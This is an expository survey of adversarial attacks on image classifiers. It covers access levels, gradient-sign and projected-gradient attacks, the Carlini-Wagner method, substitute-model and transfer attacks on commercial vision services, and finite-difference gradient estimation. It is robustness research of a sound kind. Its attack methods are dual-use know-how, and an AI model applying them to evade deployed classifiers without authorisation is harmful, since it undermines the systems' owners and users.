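# White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks, and the Estimation of Gradients by Finite Differences

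## What an attacker can see and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the standard illustration, someone changes the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, and a program that had labelled the picture correctly now labels it as another animal. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with this case and states that most convolutional networks, a design long common in image recognition, have this weakness.

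Adversarial attacks are older than the current generation of models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early instances to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when other researchers showed that adversarial examples existed for the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. Work on deep neural networks followed with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error. A hardly perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

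How an attacker finds such a change depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, and can calculate for all pixels at once which direction of change pushes the model toward an error. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. This attacker has to estimate the direction by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs, take it from another model, or search without it.

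### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function from a long list of numbers to a short one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out the usual notation, in which a grey-scale image of h by w pixels is a vector of hw numbers, a colour image is a vector of 3hw numbers, and each number lies between 0 and 1. The length of the vector is the dimension, d, which is 784 for a grey-scale image 28 pixels on a side and 268,203 for a colour image 299 pixels on a side. An attacker who must probe each coordinate of that colour image separately needs at least 268,203 probes.

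The short list holds one score per class. A worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, has an image of only four pixels and three classes: cat, chicken and dog. The classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. Here the logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The softmax function then turns logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

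$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The three exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, chicken. Adding the same constant to all three logits does not change the probabilities, so someone who sees the probabilities can take logarithms to recover the differences between logits, which alone determine the label, but not the logits themselves.

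An attacker needs a single number to raise or lower, called the loss. The most common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to one chosen class. If the model gives "chicken" a probability of 0.69 and "dog" 0.10, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, when the picture shows a chicken, and −log 0.10, or about 2.30, when it shows a dog. Whether the model is right or wrong would be a poor substitute for the loss, because it changes only when the label flips, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. In the textbook, this point is about training a model, but it also applies to attacks, and it is why attacking is hard for someone who sees only labels.

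The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of d rates, one per coordinate, each giving how fast the loss changes as that coordinate increases. Training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, which an attack leaves unchanged while it alters the image.

For the four-pixel classifier a few lines of arithmetic give the gradient, because each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. With chicken as the true class, the loss changes with the three logits at rates of 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, which are the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (0, 1, 0). Suppose the first pixel enters the three logits with weights 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2. The rate for that pixel is then

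$$0.5 \times 0.21 + (-1.0) \times (-0.31) + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.435,$$

and brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.004. An attacker who did not know the weights could measure the loss before and after that small brightening, divide the difference by 0.01, and get nearly the same rate. That quotient is a finite difference.

A deep network is a long composition of such steps with non-linear functions between them. Backpropagation computes all d rates in one pass from the loss back to the pixels, but they are accurate only near the image where they were computed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) ranked the pixels of a photograph by the size of their rates, because a small change to a pixel with a large rate changes the class score a lot. The sign of the rate shows whether increasing the pixel's value raises or lowers the score.

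### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example in the form that attack papers generally use. Given a natural input $x$, a distance measure $D$ and a small perturbation limit $\epsilon$, an input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. The definition assumes that changes within the limit never alter what the picture truly shows, so a new label must be a mistake.

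An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The untargeted attacker raises the cross-entropy loss of the true class, and the targeted attacker lowers that of the chosen class. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest wrong class, and the hardest. For some systems, only one direction of error matters. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to label it benign and gains nothing if the detector labels a benign program malicious.

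Two measures of distance dominate. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change. Its $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single coordinate, and its $\ell_2$ size is the ordinary Euclidean length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

In the four-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.05 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.05 and an $\ell_2$ size of 0.10. Changing only one pixel by 0.10 gives 0.10 on both measures. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 therefore permits the first change but not the second, while an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.10 permits both. When every coordinate changes by the same amount, the gap between the two measures grows with the number of coordinates. Changing every coordinate of the 299-pixel colour photograph by 0.05 still gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.05, but the $\ell_2$ size is about 26, so a limit must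 be stated together with its measure.

The smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record is 1/255 of the full range, about 0.004. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier should not respond to changes finer than the precision of its input, but explained why it may. If a score is a weighted sum of d pixels, with weights of average magnitude m, an attacker can raise it by $\epsilon m d$ by moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The effect grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. With $\epsilon$ = 0.004, m = 0.01 and d = 268,203, the score rises by almost 11, and a gap of that size between two logits makes one class more than 40,000 times as probable as the other.

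Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each pixel independently moves up or down by 0.004 with equal probability, the typical change in the score is $\epsilon m \sqrt{d}$, or about 0.02. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can therefore change the score roughly 500 times as much, within the same limit, as one who guesses. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the argument to carry over, with the signs of the gradient in place of the signs of the weights, which would make the gradient valuable to know or estimate.

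Neither measure of distance tracks human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which is better. Carlini and colleagues call constraining attackers by such norms "highly limited" as a model of real threats. A malware author, for example, cares whether the program still works, not how many bytes differ. They still defend the practice, arguing that it makes robustness well defined and that a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

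### Levels of access

The NIST taxonomy classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data, the architecture (how the network's layers are arranged) and the hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send queries. In each query, the attacker sends the model one input and receives its output. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere between these two levels.

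Taken literally, the first definition is stricter than common usage. The taxonomy's general scheme classifies an attacker who has every parameter but not the training data as gray-box, but its discussion of white-box attacks on deployed models requires only the architecture and parameters, as do most attack papers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists the architecture, the parameters and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, while *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, adds the distribution of the training data. Common usage fits the mathematics better, because calculating an input gradient requires the parameters, the image and a label, but not the training data.

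Black-box access has levels, which differ in how much information each query returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes these levels by the feedback that the model's interface gives. Together with the NIST categories, they form a scale of attacker access.

| Access | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full parameters (white-box) | Architecture and parameters, hence exact gradients | A model whose weights are free to download |
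| Partial knowledge (gray-box) | Some of the internals | The architecture is public, the parameters are not |
| All class scores | A score for every class, at each query | A model that runs encrypted on the attacker's own machine |
| Top scores only | Scores for the few likeliest classes | Google's Cloud Vision service in 2018 |
| Label only | The predicted class | A face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "no match" |
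| No queries | No feedback before the real attempt | Malware aimed at a victim's private scanner |

With all the class scores, an attacker can compute the cross-entropy loss for any class at any image, and lacks only its derivatives. A targeted attack is harder when only the top scores are available, because the target class usually starts outside the list and so has no visible score to increase. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, also found that the scores from Google's service did not sum to one and that the number of classes it returned varied from query to query. With labels only, the attacker again faces the step function. With no queries, the attacker has to make adversarial examples on another model and hope they transfer. NIST calls attacks that use scores score-based and attacks that use only labels decision-based;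 the latter are also called "label-only" or "hard-label" attacks.

The ladder ranks how much information an attacker receives, but published attacks that use more information do not always perform better. An attacker who receives the top class's score can ignore it, so the best possible attack with the score is at least as good as the best without it. Yet when Suya and colleagues built a new attack for models that return only the top class and its score, an existing attack that ignored the score mostly outperformed it. They had found only one earlier attack designed for this setting, which suggests that the result reflects a lack of research more than a real limit.

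The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers, which can mislead readers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classes every attack that queries the target model as gray-box, because the model's responses reveal something about it, and reserves "black-box" for attacks that never query it. Under the more common usage, which NIST shares, both kinds are black-box.

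### Why study an attacker who knows everything

Few owners of commercial models release their parameters. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical, but they say white-box analysis is needed to test a system, and any proposed defence, against the worst case. Random testing cannot do this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, while an adversary who can steer towards the failure may find it quickly.

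Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and a defence that relies on a secret design then fails. A defender may still keep some small secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output would not be an acceptable secret, because an attacker could find it by subtraction.

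A model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those who know less, but surviving black-box attacks doesn't show that it would withstand white-box ones. In practice no one can run every white-box attack, and a model that withstands the ones tried may still fall to an attacker who knows less. This can happen when a defence makes the model's gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. A white-box attack that relies on those gradients will then fail where a cruder attack succeeds.

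### Success rate, size of change, number of queries

Researchers judge an attack by how often it succeeds, how large a change it makes and, for black-box attacks, how many queries it uses. None of these measures means much alone. Any attack succeeds if the limit on the change is loose enough to let it replace the whole image with one from another class. An untargeted attack on a classifier that is right 80% of the time succeeds on a fifth of the images without changing them, so evaluations usually start from images that the model classifies correctly. Some papers report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed limit, while others report the smallest change that succeeds.

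Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Given all the class scores, their attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Given only the top class and its score, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. Given only the label, it succeeded on 90% of a set of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

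## Attacks that use the model's gradient or a copy's (2013 to 2017)

An attacker who holds a model can compute its whole gradient for about the price of running it two or three times, however many pixels the image has. A classifier with only three inputs is enough to show why. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and its logit is the weighted sum of the inputs. The logistic function, which is softmax for two classes, turns the logit into the probability of class A, and the classifier answers A when the logit is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4),

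$$z = 2(0.6) - 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) = 1.2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.2}} = 0.769.$$

Suppose that A is the correct answer. The cross-entropy loss is then −log 0.769, or 0.263. To find the gradient, a computer starts at the loss and works backwards. The loss changes with the logit at a rate of p − 1, about −0.2315, and the logit changes with each input at a rate equal to that input's weight. The gradient is therefore

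$$-0.2315 \times (2,\ -1,\ 0.5) \approx (-0.463,\ 0.231,\ -0.116).$$

The computer calculates the factor −0.2315 once and uses it for all three inputs. A fourth input would add one multiplication, whereas a finite difference for that input would require running the whole model again. The same saving is possible at every layer of a deep network, because the computer uses the rates for one layer to calculate all the rates for the layer before it.

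Backpropagation is reverse-mode automatic differentiation applied to neural networks. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015), Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues state that computing a gradient this way always takes less than six times as many operations as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as many. When they timed a formula from thermodynamics with 50 variables, computing the gradient took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula with reverse mode and 28.6 times as long with finite differences. As they added variables, the ratio for reverse mode hardly changed, while the ratio for finite differences kept growing. For a colour image 299 pixels on a side, finite differences require at least 268,204 runs of the model, so backpropagation takes roughly 100,000 times less computation.

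*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), a review, calls this the "cheap gradient principle". The backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass, so the computer must either store them, which takes memory, or calculate them again. This rarely stops an attacker, because training a network has the same requirement.

### The first gradient attacks

Spam and malware filters were an early target. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, considered a classifier that computes a score g(x) and flags the input as malicious when the score is zero or more. Their attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for

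$$\min_x\ g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where d measures how much the attacker has had to change. The attack takes a small step against the gradient of g and, if the step has gone beyond the permitted distance, moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until the score stops falling. Biggio and colleagues minimised the score instead of stopping just past zero, because a defender could undo a bare success by shifting the threshold slightly.

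Biggio and colleagues also noticed that the descent can mislead an attacker who has only an imperfect copy of the classifier. A classifier learns little about regions where it has no training data, so its score there can be nearly arbitrary. Following the copy's gradient may take the sample into such a region, where it evades the copy but not the real classifier. They therefore added a term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate samples. This makes it more likely to evade the real classifier, but may require more changes to the sample. They mainly tested detectors of malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but can't safely remove it, and reported that these detectors were easy to evade.

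Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper brought the subject to deep networks, asked for the smallest change r to an image x that produces a chosen label l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve exactly, because the label is a step function of the pixels. They replaced it with

$$\min_r\ c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x + r,\ l),$$

and searched for the smallest constant c at which the solution still received the label l. (With the roles of the two terms in mind, a small c puts the weight on changing the label and a large c on keeping the change small.) The solver was L-BFGS, a standard method that builds up an estimate of the loss's curvature from successive gradients. It found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to zero. Random noise of size 1, which made the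 digits barely readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified.

### One step in the direction of the signs

L-BFGS needs many gradients for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an attack that needs only one, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Here y is the true label and L the loss. The method treats the loss as a weighted sum of the inputs, with the gradient's rates as the weights, and so moves every coordinate by the full ε, however small its rate. For a linear score with weights w, the total movement is

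$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

In the three-input classifier, the signs of the gradient are (−, +, −), and the absolute weights add up to 3.5. A step of 0.35 changes the input from (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.25, 0.55, 0.05) and lowers the logit by 0.35 × 3.5 = 1.225, to −0.025. The probability of class A falls from 0.769 to 0.494, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. Any step above 1.2 / 3.5, about 0.343, would have been enough to cause the error.

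The change of 0.35 is large because the classifier has only three inputs. If it had 300 inputs, with the same three weights repeated a hundred times and the same logit, a change of 0.0035 to each input would flip the class.

The signs of the gradient are the right choice only for an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Under a Euclidean limit, the best direction is the gradient itself. In the three-input case, the path along the gradient reaches the boundary at a Euclidean distance of 0.524, compared with 0.594 for the path along the signs. But it moves the first input by 0.457, which exceeds an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.35.

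For logistic regression, the model in this example, the fast gradient sign method is exact, meaning that no other change within the limit does more harm. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method isn't guaranteed to find the most harmful change for a deep network, but the same step made one misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. The step is a quarter of the brightness range, which is a lot for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was reasonable for digits because each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people still read the altered digits easily.

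They took this success as evidence for their view that deep networks behave much like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can calculate exactly where a line from an image to its adversarial version crosses from one linear piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, and sign directions crossed more of them than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because Carlini and Wagner measured the logit of the target class along such lines, for 1,000 images from each of two datasets, and found it close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. The logit can follow a nearly straight line across many pieces if their slopes are similar, and the overall slope matters more to an attacker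 than the number of pieces.

### Many small steps

Where the loss does bend, a gradient from the starting point goes out of date along the way. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value and to the range of valid pixels. Recomputing the gradient at each step helps only if the model is non-linear. On the three-input classifier, which is linear, the signs never change, so four steps of 0.1 under a limit of 0.35 reach (0.25, 0.55, 0.05), the same point as the single sign step.

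Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard white-box attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from random points inside the permitted region and used it both to attack networks and to train them on fresh adversarial examples throughout training. The following results are for one network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8 out of 255 brightness steps.

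| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One sign step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| 7 projected steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| 20 projected steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| 7 projected steps | A second network with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| 7 projected steps | A second network with ordinary training | 86.0% |

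Using twenty gradients instead of one thus gained the attacker about ten percentage points, so testing a network against only a single step can overstate its robustness. In the same experiments, networks trained only against single sign steps with a large perturbation limit learned to withstand those steps but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

Mądry and colleagues found that the attack reached a similar loss wherever it started, even though the surface is so irregular. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended at many different places, far apart from each other, with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than projected gradient descent. They admit that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist, but such points would be hard to find with gradients.

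### Looking for the smallest change

Projected gradient descent fixes a limit and raises the loss within it. Carlini and Wagner returned to the earlier aim of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. For Euclidean distance they minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class i. The function f measures how far the target class trails the leader. With logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, and dog as the target, f is 2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9. It reaches zero when dog draws level. If κ is zero, the attack then has no reason to push further and can spend its remaining effort on shrinking the change. If κ is 1, it pushes until dog leads by 1. An attacker who wants the example to survive on a different model can set κ high.

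Carlini and Wagner kept each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh w + 1), which stays in that range for any w, and searching over w. They chose c by repeating the search with different values and narrowing these down to the smallest that still succeeded.

The choice of f mattered a good deal. They compared seven candidates on handwritten digits with random target classes. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded but needed an average change of 4.35 in Euclidean length, against 3.47 for the difference of logits. A loss based on the probability of the target class, which stops falling once that probability reaches one half, succeeded only 55% of the time. That probability is almost flat around a confidently classified image, so c had to average about a million for the search to move. Outside the flat region the gradient grew steeply, and with the same c the loss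 then outweighed the penalty on the size of the change. The difference of logits changes at a fairly even rate along the path, so one value of c suits the whole search.

In these comparisons, each attack tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps for each, which took 200,000 gradients per image. Carlini and Wagner say that a tenth of the steps usually gave nearly the same result. Even so, only someone who could compute gradients quickly would design an attack like this. One-sided finite differences on a 784-pixel digit take 785 queries per gradient, so the full search would take 157 million queries.

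The computation makes the attack reliable. It succeeded on every image tested, even against networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### Training a copy of the target

Someone who can only send inputs to the model can't use these methods unless another model's gradient works in place of the target's. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that it sometimes does. Adversarial examples made for one of their small digit networks caused a second network, with a different number of units, to misclassify 20.3% of images, although larger random noise caused no errors. Examples made for the second network caused the first to misclassify only 6.6%. Biggio and colleagues had described an attack of this kind, in which the attacker collects data like the target's, has the target label it, trains a substitute model on those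 labels, and attacks the substitute.

The difficulty is collecting enough data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how an attacker who sees only the target model's labels can start with about a hundred images and generate the rest. The procedure has four steps.

1. Send the images to the target and record the label it returns for each.
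2. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
3. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's score for the recorded label, and make a new image by moving every pixel a small distance λ according to the sign of its rate.
4. Add the new images to the old ones and start again.

Each round doubles the set, so n starting images lead to $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries after ρ rounds. The new images lie where the substitute's output changes fastest, because the target's answers there are the most useful for locating the boundaries between classes. When Papernot and colleagues queried images made with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

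They tried this on three commercial services that automatically trained models on data that customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, to MetaMind's service, which trained a deep network with 94.97% accuracy but did not let them see its design. To attack this network, they trained a substitute using 6,400 queries, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but sign steps of 0.3 computed on it made MetaMind's network misclassify 78.72% of images. Starting from 150 real MNIST digits instead raised this to 84.24%.

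Attacks on Amazon's and Google's services needed fewer queries. With 800 queries and a logistic-regression substitute, the attack made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19% of images and Google's 88.94%. A variant that generated new images from a random selection of the old ones, which stops the doubling, reached 97.72% on Google's model with 2,000 queries. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain why such a simple copy worked so well.

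These figures count every misclassified image, including those the models got wrong without any attack, about 8% for Amazon and Google and 5% for MetaMind. The step of 0.3 is also large, and the models were not the companies' own products. Ilyas and colleagues point out that customers were meant to train Google's Prediction API on their own data, whereas Google had trained Cloud Vision on a vast collection of its own. Papernot and colleagues knew exactly what the training data were, although their simulated attacker did not use them.

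The method still saves queries, because the attacker trains the substitute once and can then attack any number of images without querying the target again. The 800 queries to Amazon were enough for 10,000 adversarial examples. The score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues used a median of 11,550 queries per image, though against a network with 1,000 classes and more than 300 times as many input coordinates. A substitute for such a network would need far more than 800 labels.

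The copy need not resemble the target closely. On traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from substitutes with 71% accuracy. They call the effect of the substitute's architecture limited, but in one comparison the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76%, and removing all convolutional layers lowered it most. The target may even have no gradient. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports transfer between neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its closest training examples.

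An attack that uses a substitute's gradient can succeed more often than one that uses the target's own. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit network on adversarial examples made with steps of 0.15, then attacked it with steps of 0.3. Sign steps from the network's own gradient fooled it on 10.12% of images, while sign steps from a substitute trained without adversarial examples fooled it on 38.54%. This is a case of gradient masking. When they trained the network with steps of 0.3 instead, the two attacks fooled it on only 0.91% and 1.31% of images, respectively.

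### Public models in place of a copy

An attacker targeting a photograph classifier may not need to train anything, because good classifiers are free to download. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used five public networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three were versions of ResNet, and the other two were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, made adversarial examples from them using one network, and tested those examples on the others.

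Untargeted examples transferred well. Between 61% and 95% of those made by repeated gradient steps fooled the second network, depending on the pair of networks. Targeted examples always produced the chosen label on the network used to make them, but did so only 0% to 4% of the time on any other network, and allowing larger changes did not help.

Liu and colleagues then attacked several networks at once. If $J_i(x')$ is the probability that network i gives to the target class, they minimised

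$$-\log \sum_i \alpha_i J_i(x'),$$

with equal weights $\alpha_i$ for four networks, and kept the fifth aside as the black box. The reasoning is that a change which works on four networks probably exploits something they have in common, and a fifth may well have it too. The chosen label now appeared on the fifth network for 11% to 46% of images, least often on GoogLeNet and most often on one of the ResNets. Untargeted examples made in this way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with smaller changes than a single source had needed.

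Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a company that sold image classification. Clarifai had not disclosed its model or training data, and it used different labels from the networks on which the images were made. They submitted 400 adversarial images and made no queries to train a substitute. Of the targeted images made on four networks, Clarifai gave 76% labels unrelated to the picture and 18% labels close in meaning to the target. For example, it labeled a viaduct "window" and "wall" when the target was "window screen". For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The percentages are approximate because Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether a label was related.

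Transfer attacks save queries but tend to distort the image more visibly. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, changes made using a single network had a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness steps out of 255, and targeted changes made using four networks had a size of about 30. They also found changes of size below 2 that fooled the source network, but these transferred poorly. Ilyas and colleagues limited the change to any pixel to about 13 steps, which keeps the root-mean-square size at or below 13.

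### Why a chosen label seldom transfers

To see what the networks shared, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that each network gave to images on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis of the plane was VGG-16's gradient, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. Each network gave the correct label in a region around the photograph, and the edge of that region was in nearly the same place for all five. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels.

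An untargeted attack only has to cross that edge. Since the edge is in nearly the same place for each network, a change that goes well past it on one network will usually cross it on another. A tiny change may not, perhaps partly because VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels inside the correct region, which none of the other networks had. A targeted attack must land in the region of one particular label, and that region's location differs between networks. On this slice each network used at most 21 of its 1,000 labels, so nearly all possible targets were absent. That also explains why a single gradient step, which explores only one line, seldom produces a chosen label even on the network that supplied the gradient.

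An attack on four networks at once has to find a point where their regions for the target label all overlap. On a second slice, the network that Liu and colleagues had held out had a much smaller region for the same label, with nearly the same centre. These maps cover a single image and illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to different models learning similar weights, so that one sign pattern works against them all. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their digit substitutes correlated with the target's, but on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found the gradients of different networks almost at right angles. These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because two random directions in 268,203 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.002, so a cosine that looks like zero may still be many times what chance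 would give. With a large change to the image, a small shared component added up over many coordinates could be enough to cross a nearby decision boundary, though it would be a poor guide to one particular label among a thousand.

### What later work adds on transfer

Similarity between models is still part of the accepted explanation for why attacks transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer to model complexity and to changes that align with a model's weights, and cites evidence that related architectures have similar adversarial changes.

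*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared substitutes trained in the ordinary way with substitutes trained to resist adversarial examples. Surprisingly, the resistant ones produced attacks that transferred better. This was true among convolutional networks, among vision transformers (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches), and from either kind to the other. A defender who publishes a robust model therefore also gives attackers a better way to create attacks on other models. The 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with this. Their resistant network was 86.0% accurate on examples from an ordinary copy but only 64.2% accurate on examples from a resistant one. However, the resistant copy had been trained the same way as the target, and this similarity may explain some of the difference.

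Transfer attacks can also succeed against robust models. *DASH* (2025) presents a new attack and tests its adversarial examples across several robust models, including a transformer. The attack's average success rate was roughly 10 to 12% better than that of the best earlier attack for three models and about the same for a fourth.

Gains of that size are hard to interpret. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest held in 2017, put the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source, the target and the data. Without queries, an attacker can't learn beforehand where in that range a particular target will fall. Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers on transfer in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) and found that the field still had no standard way to evaluate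 these attacks, so published comparisons may favour one method unfairly. They propose a common benchmark.

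## Finite differences, one input coordinate at a time (2017)

An attacker who can read the target's scores can estimate the target's own gradient, without training a substitute or relying on transfer. The attacker uses a technique from numerical analysis, taking a finite difference for each input coordinate in turn. According to *Prior Convictions* (2018), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) were the first to build a black-box attack on finite differences in this basic form, in *ZOO*. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimization, which uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. The quality of the estimate depends on how far the attacker moves the input and how precisely the target reports its scores, and the number of queries depends on the number of coordinates.

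### Forward and central differences

Let φ(t) be the loss as a function of one input coordinate t, with the other coordinates unchanged. Taylor's theorem gives the loss a short distance h away in terms of the derivatives at t:

$$\varphi(t+h) = \varphi(t) + h\,\varphi'(t) + \frac{h^2}{2}\varphi''(t) + \frac{h^3}{6}\varphi'''(t) + \dots$$

Subtracting φ(t) and dividing by h gives the forward difference:

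$$\frac{\varphi(t+h) - \varphi(t)}{h} = \varphi'(t) + \frac{h}{2}\varphi''(t) + \dots$$

The first term on the right is the derivative the attacker wants, and everything after it is error. Numerical analysts call this truncation error because it comes from cutting the series short. When h is small, the error is roughly proportional to h, so halving h roughly halves the error.

A central difference measures the loss on both sides of t. In the series for φ(t − h), the terms with odd powers of h change sign. Subtracting that series from the one for φ(t + h) cancels φ(t) and the term with the second derivative, and dividing by 2h leaves

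$$\frac{\varphi(t+h) - \varphi(t-h)}{2h} = \varphi'(t) + \frac{h^2}{6}\varphi'''(t) + \dots$$

The error is now proportional to h squared, so halving h cuts it to a quarter. However, the attacker needs two queries per coordinate, whereas forward differences need one per coordinate plus a single shared query at the starting point.

For the three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the central difference is much more accurate than the forward difference. At the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), the loss is 0.26328, and its true rate of change with respect to the first input is −0.46295. Raising the first input by 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.25869, and lowering it by 0.01 raises the loss to 0.26795. The forward difference is about −0.459 and the central difference about −0.463. Before rounding, their errors are about 0.004 and 0.00001, respectively.

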